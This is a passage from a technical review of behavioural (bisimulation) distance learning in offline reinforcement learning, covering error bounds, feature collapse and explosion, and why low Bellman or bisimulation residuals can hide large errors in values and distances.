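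They prove a second bound for average errors, where $\xi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$:

$$|V(s_1) - V(s_2)| \le K\,d(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)) + \frac{L_R^{\text{avg}} + \gamma K L_P^{\text{avg}}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right)$$

Suppose the numerator of the fraction is 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the fraction is 0.1. For two states that each take up 10% of the policy's time, the second term adds 2. If one of them takes up only 0.1%, it adds 101. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can't differ by more than 10, so the bound no longer rules anything out. For a state the policy never visits, the term is infinite.

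This theorem averages over the states that the policy under study visits. An offline dataset comes from the behaviour policy, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a new policy trained on that data.

A novelty score needs a slightly different guarantee, that a small learned distance implies a small true one. Gelada and colleagues prove this for the bisimulation metric, but only with worst-case errors. They speculate that a version for average errors is possible, and say it would require a more general metric.

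Later work has the same gap between the training objective and the theory. DBC minimises a squared error averaged over batches, but its bound on value contains the largest error in the learned distance over all pairs of states. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) derives a bound that adds up the worst errors of the distance, the reward model and the dynamics model. With the standard weights and γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the dynamics error by 180. Distances in this case can reach 10, so a dynamics error of 0.056 at a single state is enough to push the bound past the whole range of possible values.

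### How feature collapse happens

In the corridor example, the encoder lost information about the warning light because no training term depended on it. Some objectives go further and reward the encoder for removing differences, which leads to feature collapse.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied a method in which an encoder feeds a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input gets further from the training points. It ought to be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, but with an encoder in front it often isn't. The reason lies in the training objective, which for $N$ training points with labels $y$ is

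$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12 \log|C| - \tfrac12\, y^\top C^{-1} y, \qquad C = \sigma_f K + \sigma_n^2 I$$

Here $K$ is a table of similarities between the training points' vectors, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_n$ are learned scales for signal and noise. The second term rewards a good fit to the labels, and the first penalises complexity. Collapse follows in four steps:

1. At the optimum the fit term always equals $-N/2$, however the encoder has arranged the points, so further gains must come from the complexity term.
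2. The complexity term improves as the determinant $|C|$ shrinks.
3. With little noise, the determinant gets close to zero when two training points have nearly the same vector.
4. An ordinary Gaussian process can't move its points, but an encoder can, so training pulls them together.

For two points with similarity $k$, the determinant of $K$ is $1 - k^2$. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.02. If the points have the same label, this only improves the objective. If their labels differ, the signal scale has to grow to fit both, so moving them together is penalised. In theory the objective can rise without limit as points move together, though a real network's limited capacity prevents this.

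These steps apply to training points. The objective has no term for inputs far from the training data, but the same encoder maps them, so training can move them too. In an illustration by van Amersfoort and colleagues, the training data form two clusters on a plane. The trained encoder squeezed the plane almost into a line and mapped a point from an area with no data onto one of the clusters.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models' uncertainty could distinguish these from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random house-number photograph gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so 0.5 is chance level. SV-DKL and GPDNN are two earlier versions of the method.

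| Model | Encoder | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | Unconstrained | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| SV-DKL | Constrained to roughly preserve distances | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | Unconstrained | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| GPDNN | Constrained to roughly preserve distances | 95.6% | 0.958 |

The constrained and unconstrained encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Even so, SV-DKL without the constraint classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly, but its uncertainty did not help identify unfamiliar ones.

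A test on familiar data can miss feature collapse because a classifier needs only the differences that separate its classes. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on a toy problem with two classes. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but one gave the two classes strongly correlated features. They conclude that test accuracy alone can't detect the collapse.

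### What carries over to behavioural distances?

A behavioural objective sets a target distance for each pair of states, and moving two states closer than their target raises the loss. It has no complexity term that rewards squeezing points together. If the target is zero, the encoder is trained to merge the two states. In a driving simulation, the DBC encoder placed views with an obstacle on the right close together, whether it was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck, because the agent had to avoid all of them.

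The side effect on unseen inputs probably carries over to behavioural training. An encoder that has learned to disregard the appearance of obstacles may also disregard what makes a new obstacle different. The simulated highway had other vehicles and barriers. If a pedestrian appeared at the roadside, the encoder might group the pedestrian with these, although a pedestrian can step into the road. This is an inference from separate findings, since van Amersfoort and colleagues didn't train on behavioural targets and Zhang, McAllister and colleagues didn't test new kinds of obstacle. Forcing the encoder to preserve distances between images would limit the effect, but it would also make it harder to merge images that differ only in appearance, which is the purpose of a behavioural distance.

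### Embeddings that collapse or explode

Behavioural objectives can also collapse for a reason of their own. When every recorded reward is the same, an encoder that maps all states to one vector fits the recursion perfectly. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong analysed this for the fixed-policy metric. If transitions are deterministic and one draws pairs of states in proportion to how often the policy visits them, then

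$$\text{average distance} = \frac{\text{average reward gap}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 in a state where it spends 0.1% of its time, and 0 everywhere else. Two random states have different rewards about 0.2% of the time, so at γ = 0.9 the average distance is 0.02, although rewards in this range allow distances of up to 10. A fully collapsed encoder has an average squared loss of only 0.002. If the dataset contains no reward, as in the two-world example, the loss is zero. The collapsed encoder then gives every unseen state a novelty score of 0.

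An agent that keeps exploring may eventually find a reward and pull its vectors apart again, but an offline agent cannot explore. The original bisimulation metric takes a maximum over actions, so it would still separate states whose rewards differ under actions the policy avoids. However, an offline agent has no record of those rewards either.

The opposite failure, explosion, comes from the dynamics head. If it always predicts next vectors that are 1.2 times as far apart as the present ones, then at γ = 0.9 the target distances grow by a factor of at least 1.08 with each round of training. After 100 rounds, they are more than 2,000 times as large. An agent with a fixed novelty threshold would raise false alarms almost everywhere. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the distances stay bounded if the predicted vectors can't leave the space of valid ones, and enforce this by limiting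 the length of every vector. With a reward range of 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 5, so no two vectors are more than 10 apart. This caps the size of an error, but X can still land anywhere within the limit.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested these failures on agents that collected their own data. In one task, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward only when the pole is almost exactly upright, within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC's vectors exploded and it failed to learn the task, while a version with the length limit reached the maximum score. In another task, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the agent needed both the length limit and an extra reward for reaching states it predicted badly. These experiments show that collapse and explosion are practical problems, but the researchers measured task scores rather than novelty scores. They also warn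 that discarding apparently irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen situations.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proposes comparing predicted rewards instead of recorded ones as another way to prevent collapse. The supporting theorem assumes that the reward predictions contain random errors. To the extent that these errors keep the vectors apart, the distances between the vectors reflect noise and give little information about consequences.

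Rewards that depend on only some features cause a milder form of the same problem. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) concludes from maze experiments that bisimulation encoders mainly capture the features that affect the reward and may miss others that matter for controlling the agent.

### Distance heads that do the encoder's work

DBC compares vectors with a fixed formula. A distance head, a network that takes two vectors and outputs a distance, is more flexible. *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) shows that such a head can meet the training target without any contribution from the encoder.

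In one experiment, researchers trained an agent with SimSR to make a simulated figure walk, and saved its transitions. They then froze the encoder and trained only a new distance head on those transitions to minimise the bisimulation residual, which is the mismatch between a learned distance and its own one-step target. An unconstrained head quickly reduced the residual even with the encoder frozen. But an agent that learned with the same kind of head walked much worse than one that used SimSR's plain cosine distance.

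Their alternative, PAMD, computes the distance from the difference between the two vectors:

$$d(z,z') = \sqrt{(z-z')^\top G(z,z')\,(z-z')}$$

A network outputs the matrix $G$, which sets how much each direction counts for a given pair, and a normalisation keeps $G$ from growing. With the encoder frozen, training this head reduced the residual only partly. When the encoder was trained too, the residual fell about as low as with the unconstrained head. PAMD raised the average score of a deterministic version of DBC from 350 to 524 on a running task and from 33 to 181 on a hopping task.

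The frozen-encoder test shows that a low residual can be weak evidence about the encoder, but it doesn't show how either head behaves at X. An unconstrained head was never trained on a pair containing X, so it extrapolates from vectors that are themselves extrapolations. It could assign X a small distance to a recorded state whose vector is far away, or a large distance to one whose vector is nearly identical. PAMD can't make the second error because its distance never exceeds the ordinary distance between the vectors by more than a tiny constant. For the same reason, it can't separate X from a recorded state if the encoder has mapped them to the same vector.

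### Useful generalisation near the data

Networks often generalise well beyond the exact inputs in their training data. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained DBC on simulated robots with coloured circles drifting across the background, then replaced the circles with real videos. The agent still worked without further training. They also froze an encoder trained on walking and used it successfully to learn standing and running.

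These results are evidence that a learned encoder's output doesn't become arbitrary as soon as the image changes. But a new background has no effect on the task, so the encoder was right to treat it as familiar. The test therefore shows only that the encoder can avoid one kind of false alarm. Checking whether it also treats important changes as familiar would require an unseen change that affects the task. The experiments with new tasks are limited in a similar way, because running depends on much the same features as walking. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues expect that the walking encoder would not work for picking up objects, because it would ignore the objects.

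Collapse is not inevitable in an unconstrained network either. In the tests by van Amersfoort and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier with no Gaussian process and no distance constraint reached an AUROC of 0.932 on house numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues compared familiar digits with unfamiliar pictures of clothing. In two older architectures, the clothing landed in regions as densely populated with training vectors as the digits did, but the two separated in a newer architecture with a constraint on its weights.

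Predictable extrapolation can make an agent more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice without seeing the input, so the classifiers tended to abstain as their predictions drifted towards that constant answer. A distance head that drifted towards its average training target would make the agent more cautious only if that average were above the agent's novelty threshold. In the sparse-reward example the average was 0.02, so the head would treat almost any new input as familiar.

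## How can the training loss be near zero while the distances are wrong?

Training minimises the bisimulation residual, but a novelty score needs a small bisimulation error, which is the gap between the learned distance and the true one. Normally nobody can measure that gap because the true distance is unknown. In the frozen-encoder test of PAMD, a new distance head lowered the residual although the encoder hadn't changed. A low residual can also be misleading when the encoder is free to learn, even for distances between recorded states.

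Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues studied the same problem for value functions in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022). Their results also apply to distances but are easier to follow for values.

### Wrong values that satisfy the Bellman equation

The Bellman error of a value estimate, ε, is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The value error, Δ, is the difference between the estimate and the true value. The two are related by

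$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$$

where $(s',a')$ is the next state and the action that the policy takes there. The minus sign allows errors to cancel. If every estimate is too high by 1, the Bellman error at γ = 0.99 is only 0.01. If the estimates are instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the Bellman error averages 1, although the values are just as far off.

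This happens even with complete data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the largest Bellman error is 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. They also trained networks on a single run of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with no relevant transition missing. A network that minimised the Bellman error directly had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39. Another network, trained on the discounted total rewards the robot actually earned, had a higher Bellman error of 2.76 but a value error of only 2.75.

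A Bellman error of exactly zero everywhere guarantees correct values when the data is complete, but not when transitions are missing. Suppose state $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, all rewards are 0, and the dataset contains only the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$. All true values are 0, but at γ = 0.9, values of 9 for $s_0$ and 10 for $s_1$ also give zero Bellman error on the dataset, because 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. Conversely, if the estimates are 0 for $s_0$ and −10 for $s_1$, the Bellman error at $s_0$ is 9 even though its value is correct.

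Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the policy can get from a recorded state-action pair to one that is not in the dataset, then infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on all the recorded pairs. The reason is that a value error adds up the Bellman errors of everything that follows:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(s',a')]$$

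Here the average is over all the pairs the policy visits from $(s,a)$ onwards, with later visits weighted less. Training can bring ε to zero at the recorded pairs, but nothing constrains it at the missing ones. The missing pairs still contribute to the average for any recorded pair from which the policy reaches them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) checks this numerically with an engine whose owner can keep or replace it at low or high mileage. The policy replaces the engine at high mileage, but the data contain only the other three combinations of mileage and action. Setting the missing value 10 too high and solving the three remaining equations gave a Bellman error of zero, up to rounding. The values of the three recorded combinations came out between 7.36 and 9.00 too high, when the true values were about 4 to 5.

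### What happened on noisier data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether training produces such errors by evaluating an expert policy on five simulated robots. They collected datasets of a million transitions each, using increasingly noisy versions of the expert. At noise level 0.3, for example, the robot took a random action 30% of the time and otherwise took the expert's action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

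They compared two training methods. Direct residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to bring them together. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the left side, towards a target computed by a slowly changing copy of the network. The results for HalfCheetah were:

| Noise level | Bellman error, direct minimisation | Value error, direct minimisation | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
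|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (on-policy) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2,441.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the expert's average true value, which was about 1,382. With direct minimisation at noise level 0.5, the two sides of the Bellman equation therefore typically differed by about 0.3, while the values were wrong by about 690 on average. From the on-policy data to the noisiest data, the Bellman error fell tenfold while the value error rose more than tenfold.

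These errors appeared even in familiar states, since the researchers measured them on new transitions collected by the same noisy policy as the training data. Chance in the environment can't explain them either, because the simulator is deterministic. The likely cause is that the expert's exact action almost never appears in the noisy data, so nearly every Bellman equation refers to a state-action pair that is missing from the data. Direct minimisation can then reduce its loss by changing the value of that pair. The estimates were usually closer to the noisy policy's value than to the expert's. On the noisiest datasets, they were the same when the researchers evaluated a weaker policy instead of the expert.

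Choosing the trained network with the lowest Bellman error can also fail. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) describes a validation method that picks the candidate with the smallest estimated residual. For the networks that Fujimoto and colleagues trained by direct minimisation, this would have worked on on-policy test data, where the correlation between Bellman error and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99. But on test data with a noise level of only 0.1, the correlation was negative for all five robots, between −0.46 and −0.83, so networks with lower Bellman errors tended to have less accurate values.

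Research also suggests that whether a residual can be trusted depends on which states the data cover. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the residual was a poor proxy unless the data came from the states that an optimal policy visits. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) proves that if the data cover the whole state space, a continuous residual that averages to zero under every bounded weighting of the states implies correct values.

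### The same problem for distances

A learned distance is a value function for pairs of states, thanks to the lifted process behind MICo, so Zang and colleagues could apply the same analysis to it. Let $G$ be the learned distance, $G^\pi$ the true one under policy π, and $\varepsilon_G$ the bisimulation residual. They derive the bound

$$|G(s_i,s_j) - G^\pi(s_i,s_j)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_G(s_i',s_j')]$$

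An average residual of 0.01 therefore allows an error of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and an error of 1 at γ = 0.99.

The derivation supports a bound that uses an average over $(s_i,s_j)$ itself and the pairs that follow it, with later pairs counting for less. Zang and colleagues instead write the average over the pairs that the policy visits in the long run. Their version gives no weight to a starting position to which the agent never returns, even though any residual there adds directly to that position's error. Both averages include pairs that the policy visits but the dataset lacks, so a zero loss on the data doesn't make the right-hand side of the bound zero.

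By their Proposition 4, if the policy can go from two recorded states to two next states missing from the dataset, then some learned distance has a residual of zero for every recorded pair but is still wrong for at least one of those pairs.

An encoder can reach near-zero training loss on a dataset of two transitions and still learn a wrong distance. Suppose state $s_i$ leads to $s_i'$, state $s_j$ leads to $s_j'$, both rewards are 0, and γ = 0.9. The encoder places $s_i$ and $s_j$ at distance 1 and the two next states at distance 1.11. The training target is 0 + 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, so the residual is nearly 0. If no reward ever follows, the true distance is 0, and the learned distance is off by 1. An encoder with a single output can produce these distances by mapping $s_i$ and $s_i'$ to 0, $s_j$ to 1 and $s_j'$ to 1.11.

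Zang and colleagues take the true distance in this example to be 0. That requires all later rewards to be equal too, and the dataset has no record of them. The next states could also be like the mine and the empty state in the earlier four-state environment, which are 10 apart. Several learned distances fit the two transitions perfectly:

| Learned distance between next states | Learned distance between present states | Residual | Error if the next states are equivalent | Error if the next states are 10 apart |
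|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The learned distance can therefore be too large or too small. The two-world argument still applies, but the uncertainty now extends to the distance between two recorded states. This distance also influences the encoder, so an error in it can affect where the encoder places other states, including new ones.

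The proposition assumes that both next states are missing, but the same problem occurs when only one is. The recursion can compute a target for a pair of states only if the dataset contains a transition out of each. When 1% of the next states have no such transition, about 2% of the pairs of next states have no target.

### When is the next step missing?

Both next states in the worked example appear in the dataset as the end points of transitions, but no transition starts from either of them. As with X at the end of a recorded run, no target corrects their vectors, so the recursion has too many solutions.

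A state that never appears in the data causes a different error. In the four-state environment, state A leads to the mine, M, 10% of the time and otherwise to the empty state, E. If the dataset contains 20 steps from A, there is a 12% chance that none of them reaches M. A then appears to lead only to E, so the recursion gives A and E a distance of 0 instead of 0.9. This may well be the only solution that fits the data, but it is correct for a different environment, in which A never leads to M.

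How common the first problem is depends on how the dataset was put together. In an unbroken run, the end point of one step is the starting point of the next, so only the last state lacks a successor. If no state occurs twice, the shares are as follows:

| Dataset | Next states without a recorded successor | Pairs of next states without a target |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs of 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.2% |
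| Complete runs of 10 steps | 10% | 19% |
| A random 10% of the transitions from long runs | 90% | 99% |

The problem is small for long, complete runs if the goal is to learn distances under the behaviour policy. An error at the end of a run is also multiplied by γ with each step back, so at γ = 0.99, 37% of it remains 100 steps earlier.

Software can make the distances worse if it mishandles the point where a recording stops. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes runs that really end, such as when a robot falls over, from runs that a time limit cuts off. Treating a cut-off as a real end sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, and the survey cites experiments in which this mistake lowered performance by 20–40% on standard robot tasks. The same mistake in learning distances would make all runs look alike after the cut-off. For example, two unrewarded steps,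 one arriving in M and the other in E, would get a target of 0 instead of 9 if the recording stopped there.

Even long, complete runs can lack almost every transition needed to learn the distance for a new policy. That distance depends on the rewards and next states that follow the new policy's actions. Wherever those actions differ from the recorded ones, the data lacks the transition, however often the state appears. Zang and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the distance for the behaviour policy, but that distance can ignore differences that matter to the new policy, such as the trapdoor.

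### An attempt to measure the gap

Zang and colleagues also tried to measure the bisimulation error on a simulated robot. They trained a deterministic policy to convergence, collected 10,000 transitions with it, and drew random subsets of these to evaluate a learned distance:

| Transitions in the evaluation set | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation error | 0.2792 | 0.2891 | 0.2880 | 0.2915 |
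| Bisimulation residual | 0.0030 | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |

All the entries are mean squares. A typical error was therefore about 0.53, compared with a typical residual of 0.03 to 0.06.

The four columns differ only in how many transitions the researchers used for evaluation, so they don't show how the error depends on the amount of training data. The researchers also report no comparison with a distance learned from complete data, so some or all of the gap could come from errors that cancel, as in the single-run experiment on HalfCheetah, rather than from missing transitions.

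The measurement has a more serious problem, which is that it doesn't use the true distance. Zang and colleagues replaced it with the difference in value between the two states, on the grounds that the two should be equal when transitions are deterministic. Even then, the difference in value is in general only a lower bound, because reward differences can cancel in the values but not in the distance. Let $r_t$ and $\tilde r_t$ be the rewards that the policy earns $t$ steps after starting from $s_i$ and $s_j$. Then

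$$d^\pi(s_i,s_j) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,|r_t - \tilde r_t| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \tilde r_t)\Big| = |V^\pi(s_i) - V^\pi(s_j)|$$

The two sides are equal only if one state's rewards are never below the other's. Suppose one state's rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. At γ = 0.99, the distance between the states is 100, but their values differ by only about 0.5. Something similar could happen with two states half a stride apart in a robot's walk, if its reward rises and falls with each stride.

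In this example, the measurement would assign an error of 99.5 to a perfect learned distance of 100, and an error of about zero to a badly wrong distance of 0.5. It can therefore overstate or understate the real error. In the randomly generated environments of Castro and colleagues, which did involve chance, the fixed-policy metric was also larger on average than the difference in value.

The experiment shows that a learned distance can have a small residual and still be far from the difference in value. It doesn't show how far the learned distance was from the true distance. The researchers could have measured this from the same simulations by adding up the absolute reward gaps between two runs instead of subtracting one run's total reward from the other's.

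### Does training find the bad solutions?

Proposition 4 proves that wrong distances with zero residual exist, but not that training finds them. Whether it does depends partly on the training method.

Suppose the true distances in the two-transition dataset are 0, and the untrained encoder places the present states 1 apart and the next states 0.5 apart, so the target is 0.45. If the two distances can move independently, direct minimisation lowers the first to about 0.70 and raises the second to about 0.77. This makes the residual zero but moves the distance between the next states further from its true value. With a fixed target, only the distance between the present states moves, and it settles at 0.45. The residual is again zero, and the remaining error comes entirely from the untrained distance between the next states.

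In a real network the two distances share weights, so correcting one also changes the other, which can help or harm. If the network always placed the next states half as far apart as the present ones, each round with a fixed target would multiply both distances by 0.45, and they would soon approach the correct value of 0. If it always placed them 1.2 times as far apart, the distances would grow without bound, as they can with a faulty dynamics head.

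Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version of this for values. A round with a fixed target reduces the largest error on the data if

$$\gamma \times (\text{largest error in the next values}) < \text{largest error in the present values}$$

Training can tolerate estimates for the next step that are up to 11% worse than the present ones at γ = 0.9, but only 1% worse at γ = 0.99. Training with a fixed target can therefore overcome missing data only if the network generalises well to the missing pairs while it is still learning.

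The behavioural methods MICo, SimSR, DBC and Zang and colleagues' method don't adjust their targets to reduce the loss, so the results for direct minimisation don't show how they behave in training. Those results are still good evidence that a low residual is an unreliable measure of accuracy. Fitted Q-evaluation is the closer comparison, and it was more accurate than direct minimisation on every noisy dataset. At noise level 0.5, its value error was 0.25 on HalfCheetah, half that of direct minimisation, and 0.10 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 0.63 for direct minimisation.

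The accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation fell on all five robots as the noise increased from zero to 0.5. On HalfCheetah, several runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2 diverged, and Fujimoto and colleagues left them out of the averages. The method's loss was also not a reliable guide to its accuracy. On test data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation between Bellman error and value error ranged from −0.90 on one robot to 0.85 on another, and the correlations were almost the same with the method's own loss in place of Bellman error.

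How well a fixed target works also depends on how much of the environment the data cover. Castro trained a network this way to predict the original bisimulation metric in a grid world with 31 cells, drawing pairs of cells and actions uniformly so that the data covered all of them. Because the exact metric was known, he could measure the error directly, and he reports that the network reached a reasonable solution within 2,500 training steps. With longer training, the combination of a maximum and a moving target could make the distances overshoot.

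*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compared two methods in a model of economic growth, using data that covered only 11 of 4,795 possible state-action pairs. Directly minimising the Bellman error reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.00014, compared with 0.209 for fitted Q-evaluation. But the average value error was 7.38 for direct minimisation and 7.31 for fitted Q-evaluation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

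In this test, the fixed target brought no measurable benefit, although it had helped a great deal on the simulated robots. One likely reason is that Fujimoto and colleagues measured the error on states like those in the training data, while the survey averaged it over the whole environment, nearly all of which was missing from the data. A novelty score is needed for states outside the training data, so the economic model is the more relevant comparison.

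## How well do behavioural representations work when trained on fixed datasets?

Because the bisimulation error is so hard to measure, most offline experiments instead test whether an encoder trained on a fixed dataset helps another algorithm learn a good policy (control) or estimate how much reward a given policy would earn (policy evaluation). Behavioural objectives did badly in an influential comparison on control but much better in two studies of policy evaluation.

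### Poor results in control

Yang and Nachum (2021), in *Representation Matters*, compared ways of training an encoder before learning a policy. They used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, with recordings of four simulated robots under policies of varying quality. For each objective they trained an encoder for 200,000 steps, froze it, and then trained a policy on its output for a million steps. They did this in three settings:

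| Setting | Data for the encoder | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recordings of mediocre policies, plus a few expert runs | Copies an expert from 10,000 or 25,000 transitions |
| Offline | Recordings of expert, mediocre or mixed policies | From the same dataset, with a penalty for straying from it |
| Online | The same recordings, with a random sensor reading blanked out | By acting in the environment, with the same blanking |

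Each setting had 16 combinations of robot and data, with five runs of each, so each objective had 240 runs across all settings. Scores ranged from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

DBC, which trains on a behavioural distance, and DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and next vectors, both performed poorly even after extensive tuning. The best objectives predicted parts of a recorded run from other parts, and most of them trained the encoder to pick out the true state from a set of alternatives. On average, pretraining improved offline scores by a factor of about 2.5. Yang and Nachum plotted the scores without listing them and left out methods that failed to converge, so it is hard to say exactly how far behind DBC was.

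The comparison doesn't show that the behavioural distance caused the poor results, because DeepMDP has no distance loss and also did badly. Both DeepMDP and DBC use a network that predicts the encoder's own next vector, which may be the weak point. Using rewards probably didn't cause the poor results, because adding reward prediction to one of the better objectives helped in offline learning. The robots' states were also short lists of physical measurements with little irrelevant detail for a behavioural encoder to remove.

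Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Pseudometric-based Action Representations for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite this comparison as evidence that bisimulation metrics for states work badly offline. They didn't repeat the test, so their paper is not a second negative result. Their own method, MERLION, measures distances between actions in a given state:

$$d(a_i,a_j \mid s) = |r(s,a_i) - r(s,a_j)| + \gamma\, W_2(P(s,a_i),P(s,a_j)) + p\,I$$

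$W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. The last term adds a penalty $p$ when one action is familiar in that state and the other is not. Whether an action is familiar depends on a separate network's estimate of how often the behaviour policy takes it. The formula compares next states directly and does not include later ones, so it avoids the recursion that allows a wrong distance to have zero residual. But for actions missing from the data, it still relies on predicted rewards and next states.

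Gu and colleagues tested MERLION on two mazes with 4,096 actions each, a video recommender with 1,000 actions and a dialogue system with 1,500. In the first maze, many actions are equivalent because the 4,096 actions produce only 722 different movements. In all four environments, two standard offline algorithms learned better policies with MERLION than with the raw actions. Performance fell when the researchers removed the penalty for actions missing from the data in two of the environments, and it sometimes collapsed when the penalty was large. The behavioural distance therefore helped offline control in these tests, but it worked best with a separate penalty for missing actions.

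### Fewer divergences in policy evaluation

Pavse and Hanna, in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), used a behavioural distance to improve fitted Q-evaluation, the fixed-target method described earlier. Their method, ROPE, applies MICo's recursion to state-action pairs but takes the next actions from the policy under evaluation. The distance therefore describes that policy, even though other policies collected the data. However, the encoder may have to encode next state-action pairs that the dataset does not contain. ROPE's analysis assumes that the data cover all the evaluated policy's actions.

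Pavse and Hanna computed the distances exactly on a grid of nine cells and grouped together all state-action pairs at distance zero. ROPE's groups matched the groups of pairs with equal value under the evaluated policy. MICo's distance was computed for the behaviour policy, which moved at random, and its groups did not match. No data were missing in this test, so the mismatch came entirely from using the distance for the wrong policy.

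They then trained ROPE on nine datasets of a million transitions each, generated in the style of D4RL. "Medium" data came from a mediocre policy, and half of the "medium-expert" data came from the evaluated policy. In the table, an error of 0 means an exact estimate, and an error of 1 means the estimate was off by as much as the evaluated policy differs from a random one. BCRL is another method of learning features for evaluation.

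| Dataset | Fitted Q-evaluation | BCRL | With ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 0.807 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.247 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.374 | 0.685 | 0.078 |
| Walker2D, random | Diverged | 1.022 | 0.879 |
| Walker2D, medium | Diverged | 0.953 | 0.462 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | Diverged | 0.962 | 0.252 |
| Hopper, random | Diverged | Diverged | 0.680 |
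| Hopper, medium | Diverged | 61.223 | 0.208 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | Diverged | 9.080 | 0.192 |

Fitted Q-evaluation diverged on six datasets and ROPE on none. But on the random datasets, where the data were least like the evaluated policy's, ROPE converged to estimates of little use, with errors between 0.68 and 0.99. Pavse and Hanna point out that rewards vary little in such data, which makes collapse more likely.

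ROPE's settings were chosen by the lowest final error, which requires knowing the right answer. But this can't explain all of ROPE's advantage over fitted Q-evaluation. On the random and medium Hopper data, nearly all ROPE runs across all settings had errors of at most 2, while no run of fitted Q-evaluation had an error below 10.

Some of the stability may have come from the network's design. ROPE's last layer squeezed every coordinate into a fixed range, and Pavse and colleagues later noted that this has much the same effect as clipping the values. When they tested ROPE without squeezing, it diverged on four of nine similar datasets. They also changed the final estimator and used a tenth as much data, so the squeezing may not account for the whole difference. In the original study, clipping the targets of plain fitted Q-evaluation also prevented divergence, although training remained unstable.

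### What KROPE's stability theorem guarantees

Pavse and colleagues designed KROPE, the successor to ROPE, to make stability easier to analyse. It replaces the distance with a kernel, a measure of similarity. Writing $x$ and $y$ for state-action pairs, the kernel is

$$k(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|r(x)-r(y)|}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[k(x',y')]$$

The encoder learns vectors whose dot product, $\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$, equals $k(x,y)$. The corresponding distance is $k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)$.

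A simple procedure, least-squares policy evaluation, then estimates values from the frozen vectors. It assumes that the value of $x$ is $\theta^\top\phi(x)$. In each round it computes a target for every recorded pair, the reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next pair, and fits θ to these targets. Let the rows of $\Phi$ be the vectors of the recorded pairs, and the rows of $\Phi'$ the average vectors of the pairs that follow. Each round multiplies the remaining error in θ by the matrix

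$$L = \gamma\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\Phi'$$

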